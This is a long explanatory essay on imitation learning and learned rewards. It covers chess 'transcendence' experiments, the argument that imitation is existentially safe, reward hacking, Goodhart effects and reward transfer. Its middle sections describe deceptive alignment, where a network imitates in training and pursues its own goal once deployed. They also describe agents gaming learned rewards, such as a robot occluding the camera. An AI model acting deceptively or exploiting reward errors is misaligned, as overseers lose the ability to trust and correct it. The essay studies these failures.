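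*Interpolation* combines knowledge held by different people. One baker knows that a loaf takes 60 minutes and that a smaller tin saves 15. Another knows that a fan saves 10. A model trained on both bakers' records could predict 35 minutes for a small tin with the fan on, which neither baker could work out alone. The prediction is right only if the two savings add together, as effects do in Cunningham's linear model.

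A model may also have better *priors*, or initial assumptions, than people do. One trained on old astronomical records might learn a cycle that no astronomer had noticed. Cunningham points out that its predictions would then depend on the wording of the prompt. The model might answer as an astronomer of the time would if asked where Venus will be, but use the cycle if asked to continue a table of observations. He knew of no clear real example.

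His fifth mechanism is *tacit knowledge*, such as the ability to recognise a persuasive text without being able to write one. Reward models already use it, so this way of exceeding human performance is an argument for learning a reward.

Cunningham also distinguishes several standards for "superhuman". Removing noise and combining specialists can be enough to beat the average person, the average of everyone's answers, or even the best individual overall. To beat the best person on every question, a model would need one of the other three mechanisms.

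### The chess experiment

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested the removal of noise in chess. They trained language models with 50 million parameters to predict the text of human games from the website Lichess, using separate models for games between players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500. The models received the moves and result of each game, but no ratings, rules or pictures of the board. They then played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess engine Stockfish, and lost any game in which they failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

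The results depended on *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely moves. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move as often as it predicts people would. Near 0, it almost always picks the likeliest move. At 0.001, the models limited to ratings of 1,000 and 1,300 both reached about 1,500, although another passage puts the 1,000 model nearer 1,450. A player with a 450-point rating lead normally scores more than 90% of the available points. The model limited to 1,500 did not surpass the players it learned from.

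A short proof explains why the temperature matters. If every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position, a perfect copy's expected score is the average of the players' scores, which can't exceed the best player's. Always choosing the most likely move can exceed it, because this works like a vote among the players. Suppose players find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise make one of six different mistakes, each 10% of the time. A perfect copy also finds the best move 40% of the time, but a copy that always chooses the most likely move finds it every time. If the players shared a misconception and made the same mistake 60% of the time, that copy would always be wrong.

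In the real games, lowering the temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the 1,000 model's chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by much more in a few positions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 resembles a player rated 1,500 who makes random blunders, but that a player rated 1,500 does not resemble a player rated 2,000 who does the same. The moves in the 1,500 data were indeed less varied, though they could measure this only in common positions, mainly openings and endgames. They say that their results show the removal of errors and give no evidence of solutions that a human expert could not devise.

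In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for the limit of such gains. They invented facts about a fictional world and simulated experts who each knew some of them. When 100 experts each had only 20% of the facts right and made independent mistakes, a model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly. Accuracy was almost perfect with enough specialists who wrote mainly about what they knew, even when each knew as little as 1% of the facts.

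Combining facts from different experts was much harder. The model had learned nearly all the separate facts, but when a question required two linked facts that no single expert knew together, it answered correctly only 34% of the time, compared with 20% for a simple statistical shortcut. More varied phrasing raised the model's score to 37%, and letting it write out the intermediate step raised the score above 60%. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework does not cover discovering new skills. On this evidence, copying can recover what a group of people collectively knows, and some of what follows from it, but it does not correct mistakes they share or supply knowledge they all lack.

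### Would a good copy be safe?

Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that imitating human behaviour closely also protects against human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that did both would be easy to tell apart from a person, and an advanced imitator probably wouldn't imitate people that badly. By contrast, they do see an extinction risk in reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which developers train to be as competent as possible.

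They answer six objections. The two strongest concern what a network might learn internally while its outputs still look human.

David Krueger objects to copying people on the grounds that goals are succinct. "Achieve X as well as possible" is often a simpler rule than "achieve X as a person would", so a network biased towards simple rules might learn the goal and a way of planning for it, then pursue X by means no person would use. Cohen and Hutter reply that the network has to fit all its data. People rarely act optimally, and a rule that produces human behaviour in most contexts but optimal behaviour in a few is more complicated than one that produces human behaviour throughout. Even very thorough human work is very different from seizing control of the world to make sure a task gets done, and a capable learner could tell the two apart.

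The reply is convincing for situations that resemble the training data. It is weaker for situations that no demonstrator faced, because the data contains no actions there that contradict the wrong rule, so the rule the network follows depends on its inductive bias. Still, the network would need far more planning ability than predicting people requires, and Krueger's argument doesn't explain why training would produce it.

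The other objection is *deceptive alignment*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. Training might produce a network containing a goal-directed subprogram that imitates people during training, so that training leaves it unchanged, and pursues its own goal once the system is in use. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a subprogram would need to represent itself as running on a computer, with outputs that affect its later parameters and eventually the world. Accurate prediction doesn't require these beliefs, since only the current prediction counts. They also argue that training would gradually remove the subprogram. Its only useful decision during training is to let the imitation through, and a fixed "yes" would do that just as well, so training would tend to put those parameters to better use.

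The point about beliefs shows that deception is unnecessary for good imitation, but not that it won't arise. A model that predicts human writing has to learn a lot about computers and AI training anyway, because people write about them. The argument that training would wear away the subprogram is better, because it identifies a pressure against deception. But it rests on reasoning about how training works, not experiments, and Cohen and Hutter concede that it depends on the network's design and is not conclusive, so the "probably" in their title seems about right.

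Their conclusion is also narrow. It covers only extinction, and a good imitation of people could still lie or commit fraud. It also compares one system with one person, but a developer could run thousands of fast copies together, and there is no human precedent for that.

A copy's safety is also in some tension with its ability to outperform people. The chess model that plays at 1,500 is already a poor imitation of a player rated 1,000. The departure is mild because the model picks moves that it predicts those players are likely to make. Reinforcement learning can take a system much further from its demonstrators, so Cohen and Hutter's argument does not apply to language models that developers train this way after the copying stage.

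## The case that optimisation magnifies errors in a learned reward

Reinforcement learning favours whatever the learned reward scores highly, including behaviour it scores highly by mistake. But the size of an error is a poor guide to how much it harms the agent's performance, since some large errors do no harm and some that look negligible ruin it.

### When a small error is harmless

Suppose the learned reward is within e of the true reward in every state. The learned and true returns of any policy then differ by at most

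e + γe + γ²e + … = e / (1 − γ)

A problem sheet from Stanford's *CS234* (2022) gives a more general version, the *simulation lemma* of Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, which also allows for errors in the dynamics.

An error in the reward can mislead the agent in two ways. It can make the policy the agent chooses look better than it is, by up to e/(1 − γ), and it can make the truly best policy look worse than it is by the same amount. The agent chooses the wrong policy only if these two effects together cover the real difference between the policies, so

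regret ≤ 2e / (1 − γ)

The lecture notes *Model approximation* (2024) prove the same bound, with an extra term for an agent that has the dynamics slightly wrong.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the largest possible return is 100. With e = 0.01, the regret is at most 2. It can reach 2. Suppose an agent can stay forever in either of two cells, with true rewards of 0.51 and 0.49, and the learned reward is 0.50 for both. If the agent picks the worse cell, it loses 0.02 at every step, or 2 in total after discounting.

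The bound holds however hard the agent optimises. Even a perfect optimiser would lose no more than 2, so optimisation is not dangerous in itself if the learned reward is accurate everywhere.

Whether 0.01 is a small error depends on the task. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that two reward functions can be arbitrarily close and still rank all policies in opposite orders. If the true rewards are 0.005 and −0.005, reversing their signs changes each by only 0.01 but makes the worst policy look like the best. An agent that optimises the reversed rewards loses 1, which is within the bound but is the full difference in return between the best and worst policies.

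### Why a low average error is not enough

Training a reward model reduces its average error over the training samples. That average can be low even when the model has a large error in a state that the samples rarely include.

Suppose an agent can go straight to either of two states and stay there. One is familiar and gives a true reward of 0.9 at every step, for a return of 90. The other appears once in 10,000 training samples and has a true reward of 0 but a learned reward of 1. The learned reward is correct everywhere else, so its average error over the training samples is 0.0001.

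If the error were at most 0.0001 in every state, the regret could not exceed 0.02. But the best policy under the learned reward goes to the rare state and stays there. Its learned return is 100 and its true return is 0, so the agent loses the entire return of 90 it could have earned. This is consistent with the uniform bound because the largest error is 1, which gives a bound of 200, more than any agent could lose.

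An error in the learned reward affects a policy's learned return in proportion to how often the policy visits the state where the error occurs. A policy that enters the rare state as often as the training data does, once in 10,000 steps, has a learned return only 0.01 above its true return. The optimised policy spends all its time in that state, so the same error puts its learned return 100 above its true return.

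This reasoning gives a more general bound. Let a be the average error over the training data, and suppose that no policy spends more than C times as large a share of its discounted time in any state as the data does. Then

regret ≤ 2Ca / (1 − γ)

With an average error of 0.0001 and C = 10, the regret is at most 0.2. In the rare-state example, C is 10,000 and the bound is 200, which guarantees nothing. Reducing the bound to 2 would require an average error of 0.000001. A low average error is therefore reassuring when the optimised policy stays close to the data. The guarantee weakens as the policy moves away from the data, as it must for an agent to behave very differently from its demonstrators.

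Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the problem. A test set of 1,000 samples has a 90% chance of not including the rare state. Even a training set of 10,000 samples has a 37% chance of missing it. If it does, the reward model's score for that state depends entirely on how the model extrapolates from other states.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues make a similar objection to grading a learned reward on a test set. Good results show that the reward is accurate on one distribution of data, and optimisation changes that distribution. Training an agent on the learned reward and measuring its true return is the obvious alternative, but it takes a lot of computation and makes it hard to tell a bad reward from poor training. Their method measures the distance between two reward functions after converting each to a standard form, so that functions that rank all policies identically are at distance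 zero. They prove that this distance gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret. Calculating it requires the true reward, so researchers can use it to test a learning method on tasks where they know the reward, but not to certify a reward model for preferences that nobody has written down.

A large environment contains many rare states, and the agent needs to find only one that the reward model overrates. If 1,000 rare states each have an independent 1% chance of a large overestimate, the chance of at least one such error is above 99.99%.

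### Choosing the best of many

The simplest kind of optimisation is to generate many candidates, score them all and keep the highest-scoring one. Suppose each candidate's score is its true value plus an error, and that both are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates will have a score of about 4.6 on average, of which half is true value and half is error. The errors average about zero across all the candidates, but picking the highest score favours candidates with large positive errors.

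Selection still helps a great deal. A candidate chosen at random has an average true value of 0, and choosing the best of 1,000 without error would give about 3.2. With a million candidates, the winner's score rises to about 6.9 and its true value to about 3.4, so the true value grows along with the overestimate. If the errors are twice as spread out as the true values, only a fifth of the winning score reflects true value. The best of 1,000 then scores about 7.2 and has a true value of about 1.4, which is still better than a random choice.

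Errors of this kind make the score misleading without making the outcome worse. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the result depends on how often very large errors occur. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential, such as e^(−x) or e^(−x/100). Extreme values are then much more common than under a normal distribution, which is light-tailed.

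Suppose the true values are still normal, but the chance that an error exceeds x is 1/x³ for any x above 1. About one candidate in 1,000 scores above 10. The chance that a candidate's true value exceeds 10 is less than one in a billion trillion, so almost all of these high scores come from large errors. The average true value is only about 0.3 among candidates that score above 10, and about 0.03 among those that score above 100. If the errors were normal, these averages would be about 5 and 50.

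Kwa and colleagues prove the general result for errors that are independent of the true value. If the error has a sufficiently regular heavy tail that is sufficiently heavier than the true value's, the average true value of candidates whose learned reward exceeds a threshold approaches the average of all candidates as the threshold rises, so extreme selection is no better than choosing at random. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of these candidates instead rises without limit.

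Heavy tails can also defeat the KL penalty that developers use to keep a language model near its starting point. Suppose the starting model's answers score above t with probability 1/t³, and a new policy raises that probability to 10/t but otherwise behaves as before. With t = 1,000, the new policy gives one of these high-scoring answers 1% of the time, which raises its average score by about 10 or more at a KL divergence of 0.15. With t = 1,000,000, it gives one only once in 100,000 answers. Its average score still rises by about 10 or more, but the divergence is only 0.0003. The policy earns a much higher average score while remaining almost identical to the starting model, and its true value barely changes. The proof shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them.

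Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found little sign of heavy tails. One reward model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model looked approximately normal, but its scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for text with an extreme score. The highest-scoring text they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the language model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. If the language model produced it 1% of the time, the average score would rise by about 0.02, at a KL divergence of about 13. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, so it could have missed worse cases.

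Light-tailed errors do not guarantee real gains from optimisation if the error depends on the true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true values have a standard normal distribution, and the score is exact for every candidate worth more than 1 or less than −1. Candidates between those values have scores with an average error of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Only about one candidate in a billion is worth more than 6, but about one in 800 is worth less than 1 and scores above 6 because of its error. At this threshold and any higher one, selection mostly finds these overrated candidates. Kwa and colleagues say the average true value of the selected candidates approaches 0 as the threshold rises, but it should approach 1, because candidates worth nearly 1 need the smallest errors to reach the threshold. With either limit, further optimisation eventually stops producing real gains.

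Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably do depend on true value, and suggest that this is why others have measured falling performance under heavy optimisation. For example, a reward model that overrates confident answers makes its largest errors on answers that are confident and wrong. The confidence that raises such an answer's score also makes the answer worse.

### Mistaking the means for the end

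A reward model can also be wrong about states it has seen many times. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) examine one likely cause in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. People choose some things for their own sake and others for what they lead to, and a learner that observes only the choices can confuse the two. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them and want to stay healthy. In reinforcement learning terms, the learner mistakes a state's value, which includes the rewards expected later, for its reward.

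Marklund and colleagues built an example with three states, which resemble waiting for a bite, reeling in a fish and landing it. In the waiting state, which is the most common, the agent receives a reward of 0. At each step that it tries to move on, it has a small chance ε of reaching the intermediate state, where the reward is −1. From there it can go on to the goal, where the reward is M, and then return to waiting. It can also stay in the intermediate state and receive −1 at every step.

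With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, an agent that always moves on waits 100 steps on average, then spends one step reeling in and one landing the fish. It earns 99 every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step. An agent that keeps the fish on the line forever averages −1 per step, the worst possible result.

Now suppose the learned reward is 5 for reeling in and is correct for the other two states. Landing a fish still gives 100, but the agent then has to wait for another, so landing every fish gives an average learned reward of about 1.03 per step. Holding a fish on the line gives 5 per step, so an agent that optimises the learned reward never lands one. Any learned reward above 0.99 for reeling in has this effect, so an error of 2 is enough, on a scale that runs from −1 to 100.

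An error of 2 per step is large compared with the 0.97 per step that the best policy earns. It looks small next to the reward of 100 only because the agent can collect that reward just once in about 102 steps. In terms of average reward, the uniform bound allows a loss of up to 2e per step, which here is 4, also more than the best policy earns.

To describe the mistake exactly, Marklund and colleagues treat the learned reward, apart from an added constant and a change of scale, as a mixture

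learned reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

where β is the degree of confusion. In the fishing example, reeling in has a value about 97 higher than waiting, because it leads straight to the fish. With β = 0.03, its learned reward is 0.97 × (−1) + 0.03 × 97, or about 1.9, so a reward function that is 97% correct is enough to ruin the outcome. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, the agent gets stuck if the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough.

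They also show how standard training could cause this confusion. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that people judge a clip by the rewards within it, but people may also consider where the clip ends. In the 10 by 10 grid, two clips that stop short of the goal both have a total reward of 0, but a person would probably prefer the one that ends nearer the goal. Suppose people add the value of the final state in this way, and each comparison is between two single steps from the same state. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the learned reward then equals the value function plus a constant. More comparisons of the same kind would not help, because the reward model already predicts people's choices perfectly. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

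The grid has the same weakness. If the learned reward is 98% true reward and 2% value, an agent that enters the goal receives 1 and the run ends. An agent that moves back and forth between the two cells before the goal never reaches it, but receives about 0.02 at every step, for a learned return of nearly 2.

According to Marklund and colleagues, an environment is vulnerable when the agent cannot visit the highly rewarding states often but can easily revisit states that lead towards them and are themselves worth much less than average. As a real example, they cite a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, in which an agent learned to play the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward. The agent had to climb a ladder to reach a key, but it stopped at the top rung and stayed there because the learned reward kept rewarding it for being close to the key.

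The same thing could happen in a practical system. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people who feel compelled to wash their hands. Patients first try to resist for a minute, then for longer periods. A reward learned from therapists' choices might give credit for each short success. The AI could then earn more reward by repeating the first exercise forever than by curing the patient, which would end the treatment.

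Rewarding progress does not have to cause this failure. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that a designer can safely add a term of the form

γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state)

where Φ is any score for how promising a state is. The agent receives a bonus for approaching the goal and pays it back when it retreats, so the additions sum to the same total for every policy. The confused reward pays for being near the goal and never takes the payment back. Marklund and colleagues recall an experiment from 1998 with a similar flaw, in which a simulated cyclist received a reward for moving closer to a goal and learned to ride around it in circles.

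Marklund and colleagues' proof covers only their three-state example, and they accept that a real learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The Atari result shows that the failure can occur outside the theory, but not how common it is. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025), Van Roy describes a possible correction, which is to fit the reward and the value separately, using a formula for people's choices that includes both.

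### Hackable rewards

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when optimising a stand-in for the true reward cannot make things worse. The paper calls the stand-in a *proxy*, and a learned reward is one example. A proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies where switching from one to the other raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

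Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values each clean room at 1. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and 0 for the other rooms is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, though the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, because a set of clean rooms with a higher proxy score is never worth less to the owner than a set with a lower score.

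Ignoring differences in the rooms' value can also be safe or unsafe. Suppose the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy gives 1 for each. Any two rooms are worth more than any one room, so counting rooms never reverses the owner's preference. But if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, cleaning it alone is better than cleaning the attic and bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together, yet the proxy scores it lower.

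The safe proxies work only because the robot has eight possible choices, one for each set of rooms. If it can also act at random, even the proxy that leaves out only the kitchen fails. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, has a proxy return of 0.5 and a true return of 0.5. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove that this holds in every environment with finitely many states and actions. If the agent can choose any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If two such sums rank policies differently and neither is constant, some small change in behaviour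 raises one and lowers the other. The result also holds if the agent considers only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic. But for any finite set of policies that behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues conclude from this that rewards learned in order to exceed human performance are almost certainly hackable and therefore cannot be safely optimised. The claim that they are hackable is convincing, but the claim that they cannot be safely optimised does not follow from the theorem. The definition of hackability counts every reversal, however small, so even a learned reward within 0.01 of the true one everywhere is almost certainly hackable, yet optimising it loses at most 2 out of 100.

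The definition also counts reversals that an optimiser is unlikely to encounter. Skalse, Howe and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes. A policy that solved climate change might have a low dishwashing score and a very high true value, which is enough to make the reward hackable. But the robot would not find that policy and then switch to one that washes dishes better. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict and that a hackable reward does not guarantee hacking.

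*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a definition of reward hacking that is closer to the practical worry. It starts with a proxy that correlates with the true reward in the situations an existing policy encounters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states the condition that hacking occurs if the policy that is optimal under the proxy has a lower true return than the existing policy. Falling slightly short of a perfect return is not enough. The rare-state example meets the condition because the optimised policy earns nothing. If the true rewards in the training data had a standard deviation of 0.3, the learned reward in that example would have a correlation above 0.99 with the true reward. Even a very high correlation therefore does not rule out hacking once the agent leaves the data.

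### Errors met by accident and errors sought out

A cloned policy reaches the states where it acts wrongly by chance. Suppose one such state comes up once in 10,000 steps, and each mistake there reduces the reward by 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the policy's expected discounted return falls by about 0.01. If a learned reward is wrong about the same state, the agent's return can fall by 90, because reinforcement learning leads the agent there.

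The contrast is weaker when a cloned policy's mistakes compound. People can also search for a policy's errors, for example by looking for prompts that make a language model misbehave.

Underestimating a reward is also less dangerous than overestimating it. Suppose the true reward in the rare state is 1 per step, but the learned reward is 0. The agent avoids that state and gets 0.9 per step elsewhere, for a return of 90 instead of 100. It misses an opportunity, but it does not seek out underestimates as it does overestimates. A reward model that gives low scores to unfamiliar states would therefore be safer, though it would also discourage the agent from finding methods that its demonstrators never used.

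An agent also has to find an overestimate before it can exploit it, but this offers little protection over a long training run. A policy that enters a state once in 10,000 steps will enter it about 100 times in a million steps, even before training gives it a reason to return. Other errors can be reached only through a long sequence of unusual actions, which a weak optimiser may never find, so a reward function that works well with one agent may fail with a more capable one. Skalse and colleagues mention a 2021 experiment in which better optimisation led a simulated running robot to do cartwheels, which raised its score so much that the simulator broke.

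They recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before anyone relies on it. In the rare-state example, anyone who looked at the results would see that the agent had achieved nothing. This check works only if people can see what the reward model missed. In one experiment that Skalse and colleagues cite, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put itself between the object and the camera, and the reward model gave it a high score. A person watching only through that camera could make the same mistake.

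## Does a learned reward carry over to new environments?

When the gap in the grid's wall moved, the true reward, unlike the policy table, still described the task. But an agent that learns from people has only an estimate of the true reward. Demonstrations from one environment fit many estimates, and two estimates that lead to the same behaviour in that environment can lead to opposite behaviour in another.

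### What one environment leaves open

In a simple example, an agent is in a corridor of three cells, A, B and C. It can press left, right, up or down, and a press towards a wall leaves it where it is. Entering C ends the run and gives the only reward, which is 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy is to press right in A and B, which gives a return of 0.9 from A.

Now change the reward by *potential shaping*, the kind of addition that Ng, Harada and Russell showed to be safe:

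r′ = r + γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state)

Let Φ be 10 in B and 0 in A and C. The new rewards look nothing like the old ones:

| Move | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 9 |
| B to C | 1 | −9 |
| B to A | 0 | −10 |
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in B | 0 | −1 |

Yet the shaped return for walking straight from A to C is 9 + 0.9 × (−9), which is still 0.9. If the agent steps back from B to A once on the way, the original and shaped returns both fall to 0.73. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that shaping lowers the return from any starting state by that state's value of Φ, whatever the agent does next. Shaping therefore lowers every policy's return from B by 10, so the best policy doesn't change.

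A demonstrator would act the same in this corridor with the shaped reward as with the true reward, so no number of demonstrations here could show which reward the demonstrator had.

How the learner stores the reward determines whether this matters later. If it stores a number for each pair of start and end cells, as in the table above, the shaped reward ranks policies correctly under any new dynamics, as long as the discount factor stays the same. But many learners store a number for each state and action, such as "pressing right in A". Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the old dynamics are then part of the reward. For example, pressing right in A gives 9 only because it led to B under the old dynamics.

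Suppose someone blocks the way from A to B and adds a ladder, so that pressing up in A now leads to B. The best policy is to press up and then right, for a true return of 0.9. The stored reward still gives 9 for pressing right in A and 0 for pressing up, so the agent presses right against the block forever, for a learned return of 90 and a true return of 0. The cloned policy in the larger grid failed in the same way, but this agent fails even though its reward fits every demonstration and it plans perfectly.

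### What demonstrations cannot guarantee

Skalse and Abate show that this problem is very general. They consider three standard models of a demonstrator: one who always acts optimally, and two who choose better actions more often but sometimes choose worse ones. Under each model, if the new dynamics differ from the old in even one state, some rewards that fit the demonstrations perfectly make the wrong policy optimal in the new environment. On their measure of distance between rewards, which runs from 0 to 1, the rewards that fit can be 1 apart however small the change in dynamics.

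The corridor shows why a slight change can be enough. If the block and the ladder are removed, but pressing right in A now fails 1% of the time, the stored reward still gives 9 for every press. That is 0.09 too much on average, and the agent still walks to C. But the demonstrations put no limit on the size of Φ, so it could just as well have been 1,000 in B. Pressing right in A would then give 900, which is 9 too much on average, and the agent would do best by walking back and forth between A and B forever.

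Storing rewards by start and end cell does not solve the problem when moves have random outcomes. Skalse and Abate describe a grid with a slippery floor, where pressing right moves the agent straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each a third of the time. The other moves slip in the same way. To put numbers on their example, suppose one reward gives 1 for every rightward outcome, while another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each rightward diagonal. Both give the opposite values for leftward outcomes and 0 for moving straight up or down. Both rewards then average 1 for pressing right, −1 for pressing left and 0 for pressing up or down, so a demonstrator would behave identically under either. On a dry floor, where pressing right always moves the agent straight right, the first reward gives 1 for pressing right and the second gives −1, so agents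 maximising the two rewards walk in opposite directions.

A new discount factor can also cause errors, even if the dynamics stay the same. If Φ is 20 in B, moving from A to B gives 18 and moving from B to C gives −19. With the original discount factor of 0.9, the return from A is still 0.9. If the agent plans with 0.99, the return becomes 18 + 0.99 × (−19), or −0.81. Staying in A gives 0, so the agent stays there. Skalse and Abate prove that demonstrations cannot rule out such errors for any change of discount factor, except in environments where actions make no difference. This could easily happen in practice, for example if an engineer wants an agent to plan further ahead than the person it learned from.

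These results concern the worst reward that fits, which a learner need not pick. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) prove that a reward learned in one environment carries over to sufficiently similar ones with a small loss. They limit the size of the rewards, which rules out a Φ of 1,000, and measure the loss in terms of return rather than with a distance that ignores scale. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that transfer from a single environment depends on what the learner assumes about the reward before seeing any demonstrations.

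### Choosing among the rewards that fit

A learner might avoid such assumptions by taking all the compatible rewards into account. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, compare three ways to choose a reward. A learner can pick any reward that fits, plan for the worst reward that fits, or average over all of them. They regard picking any reward as too optimistic and planning for the worst as often too cautious, and they work out the average exactly.

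An average needs a weight for each reward. Giving equal weight to every reward with entries between −1 and 1 seems neutral, but Lazzati and Metelli show that it makes some demonstrated policies more likely than others before anyone has seen a demonstration. They remove this bias by limiting the values that a reward produces instead of the rewards themselves. The average then has a very simple form. For a demonstrator who always acts optimally, it is

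- 1 for the demonstrated action in each state the demonstrator visited
- 0 for every other action in those states.

In the usual model of a demonstrator who acts partly at random, the average reward for an action is the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes it.

The average of all the compatible rewards just rewards copying the demonstrator. Lazzati and Metelli prove that an agent that optimises it in the original environment also does as well as possible under the true reward. In the blocked corridor, however, this average reward gives 1 for pressing right in A, so the agent pushes against the block forever. They found similar behaviour in simulations on a 10 by 10 grid, where they reversed the arrow controls so that pressing left moved the agent right. Under the resulting policies, the agent tried to repeat the demonstrator's presses in the cells the demonstrator had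 visited.

A learner with demonstrations from one environment and no other assumptions has no grounds for preferring the true reward to a reward for copying the demonstrator. This is a serious problem for the claim that rewards transfer better than policies. Fu and colleagues had already found that the logarithmic reward often just encouraged an agent to mimic the demonstrator, even after the environment had changed.

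*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), by the same two researchers, develops the worst-case approach, which is to choose the policy that performs best under the least favourable reward that fits the data. Such a policy is hard to compute in general. The paper's algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles the narrower task of judging which of two policies is preferable, with guarantees on the data and computing time it needs.

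A preference for simple rewards is a more promising assumption. In a table of rewards by state and action, the corridor's true reward has one non-zero entry and the shaped reward has five, so a penalty like Ng and Russell's would favour the true one. Skalse and Abate note that this preference could make the learned reward accurate with high probability if true rewards also tend to be simple. Their impossibility results do not rule this out, because they cover every possible reward and not just the likely ones.

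### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu and colleagues assumed instead that the reward depends only on the agent's current state. In the corridor, such a reward cannot give 9 for pressing right in A and 0 for pressing up in A, so it cannot contain the shaping term that trapped the agent.

If the true reward and a learned reward that explains the demonstrations both depend only on the state, then a policy that is optimal for the learned reward is provably optimal for the true reward under any dynamics. The proof assumes that the demonstrator acts partly at random, so that the frequency of each action shows how strongly the demonstrator prefers it. It also requires the environment's states to be sufficiently connected, which holds if the agent can get from any state to any other and can also stay where it is.

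Fu and colleagues also state the converse, that a reward must depend only on the state to work under all dynamics. This is true of rewards defined on state and action, but not of rewards that also depend on the next state, because by Skalse and Abate's rule, shaping leaves the best policy unchanged under any dynamics.

However, a reward that depends only on the state cannot represent a preference about actions, such as using less energy to reach the same place.

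Fu and colleagues built the restriction into a method called *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning*, or AIRL. One network learns to tell the demonstrator's moves from the agent's, while the agent learns to fool it. The score that the network gives a move has the form

g(state) + γh(next state) − h(state)

The function g is the reward, and h is meant to absorb any shaping. If the environment has no randomness and the true reward depends only on the state, g ends up equal to the true reward plus a constant, and h ends up equal to the value function plus a constant. Engineers can then discard h and use g to train a policy in a new environment.

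An older method, *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), also trains a network to distinguish the agent from the demonstrator, but it is designed only to produce a policy. Once the agent copies the demonstrator perfectly, the network gives every move a 50% chance of being the demonstrator's, so the network contains no usable reward.

### The ant with disabled legs

The best-known early test of these methods used a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant". The demonstrator ran forward on four working legs. The test robot had two of its legs disabled and shrunk, so it needed a very different gait to run in the same direction. *f-IRL* (2020) repeated this test with a method that learns a state-only reward by matching how often the demonstrator visits each state. The returns were:

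| What was carried over to the disabled ant | Return |
|---|---|
| Policy learned by GAIL | −29.9 |
| Reward learned by AIRL | 130.3 |
| Reward learned by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning | 145.5 |
| Reward learned by f-IRL | 141.1 |
| True reward | 315.5 |

The copied policy failed completely on the disabled ant. Agents trained on each of the three learned rewards did move forward, but they earned only 41% to 46% of the return achieved with the true reward. On the normal ant, an agent trained from scratch on f-IRL's reward achieved 82% of the demonstrator's return. Some of the shortfall on the disabled ant may come from the change of body, although the percentages are relative to different benchmarks.

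The scores for GAIL and AIRL come from Fu and colleagues' original work. In the f-IRL researchers' own tests, AIRL performed badly on the normal ant even after extensive tuning, so they could not test its reward further.

The comparison was also uneven, because the reward-based agents trained on the disabled ant while the GAIL policy had to work without further training. The result shows that a frozen policy can fail badly when the body changes, but not how well a copied policy would have done with some training on the new body or a few new demonstrations.

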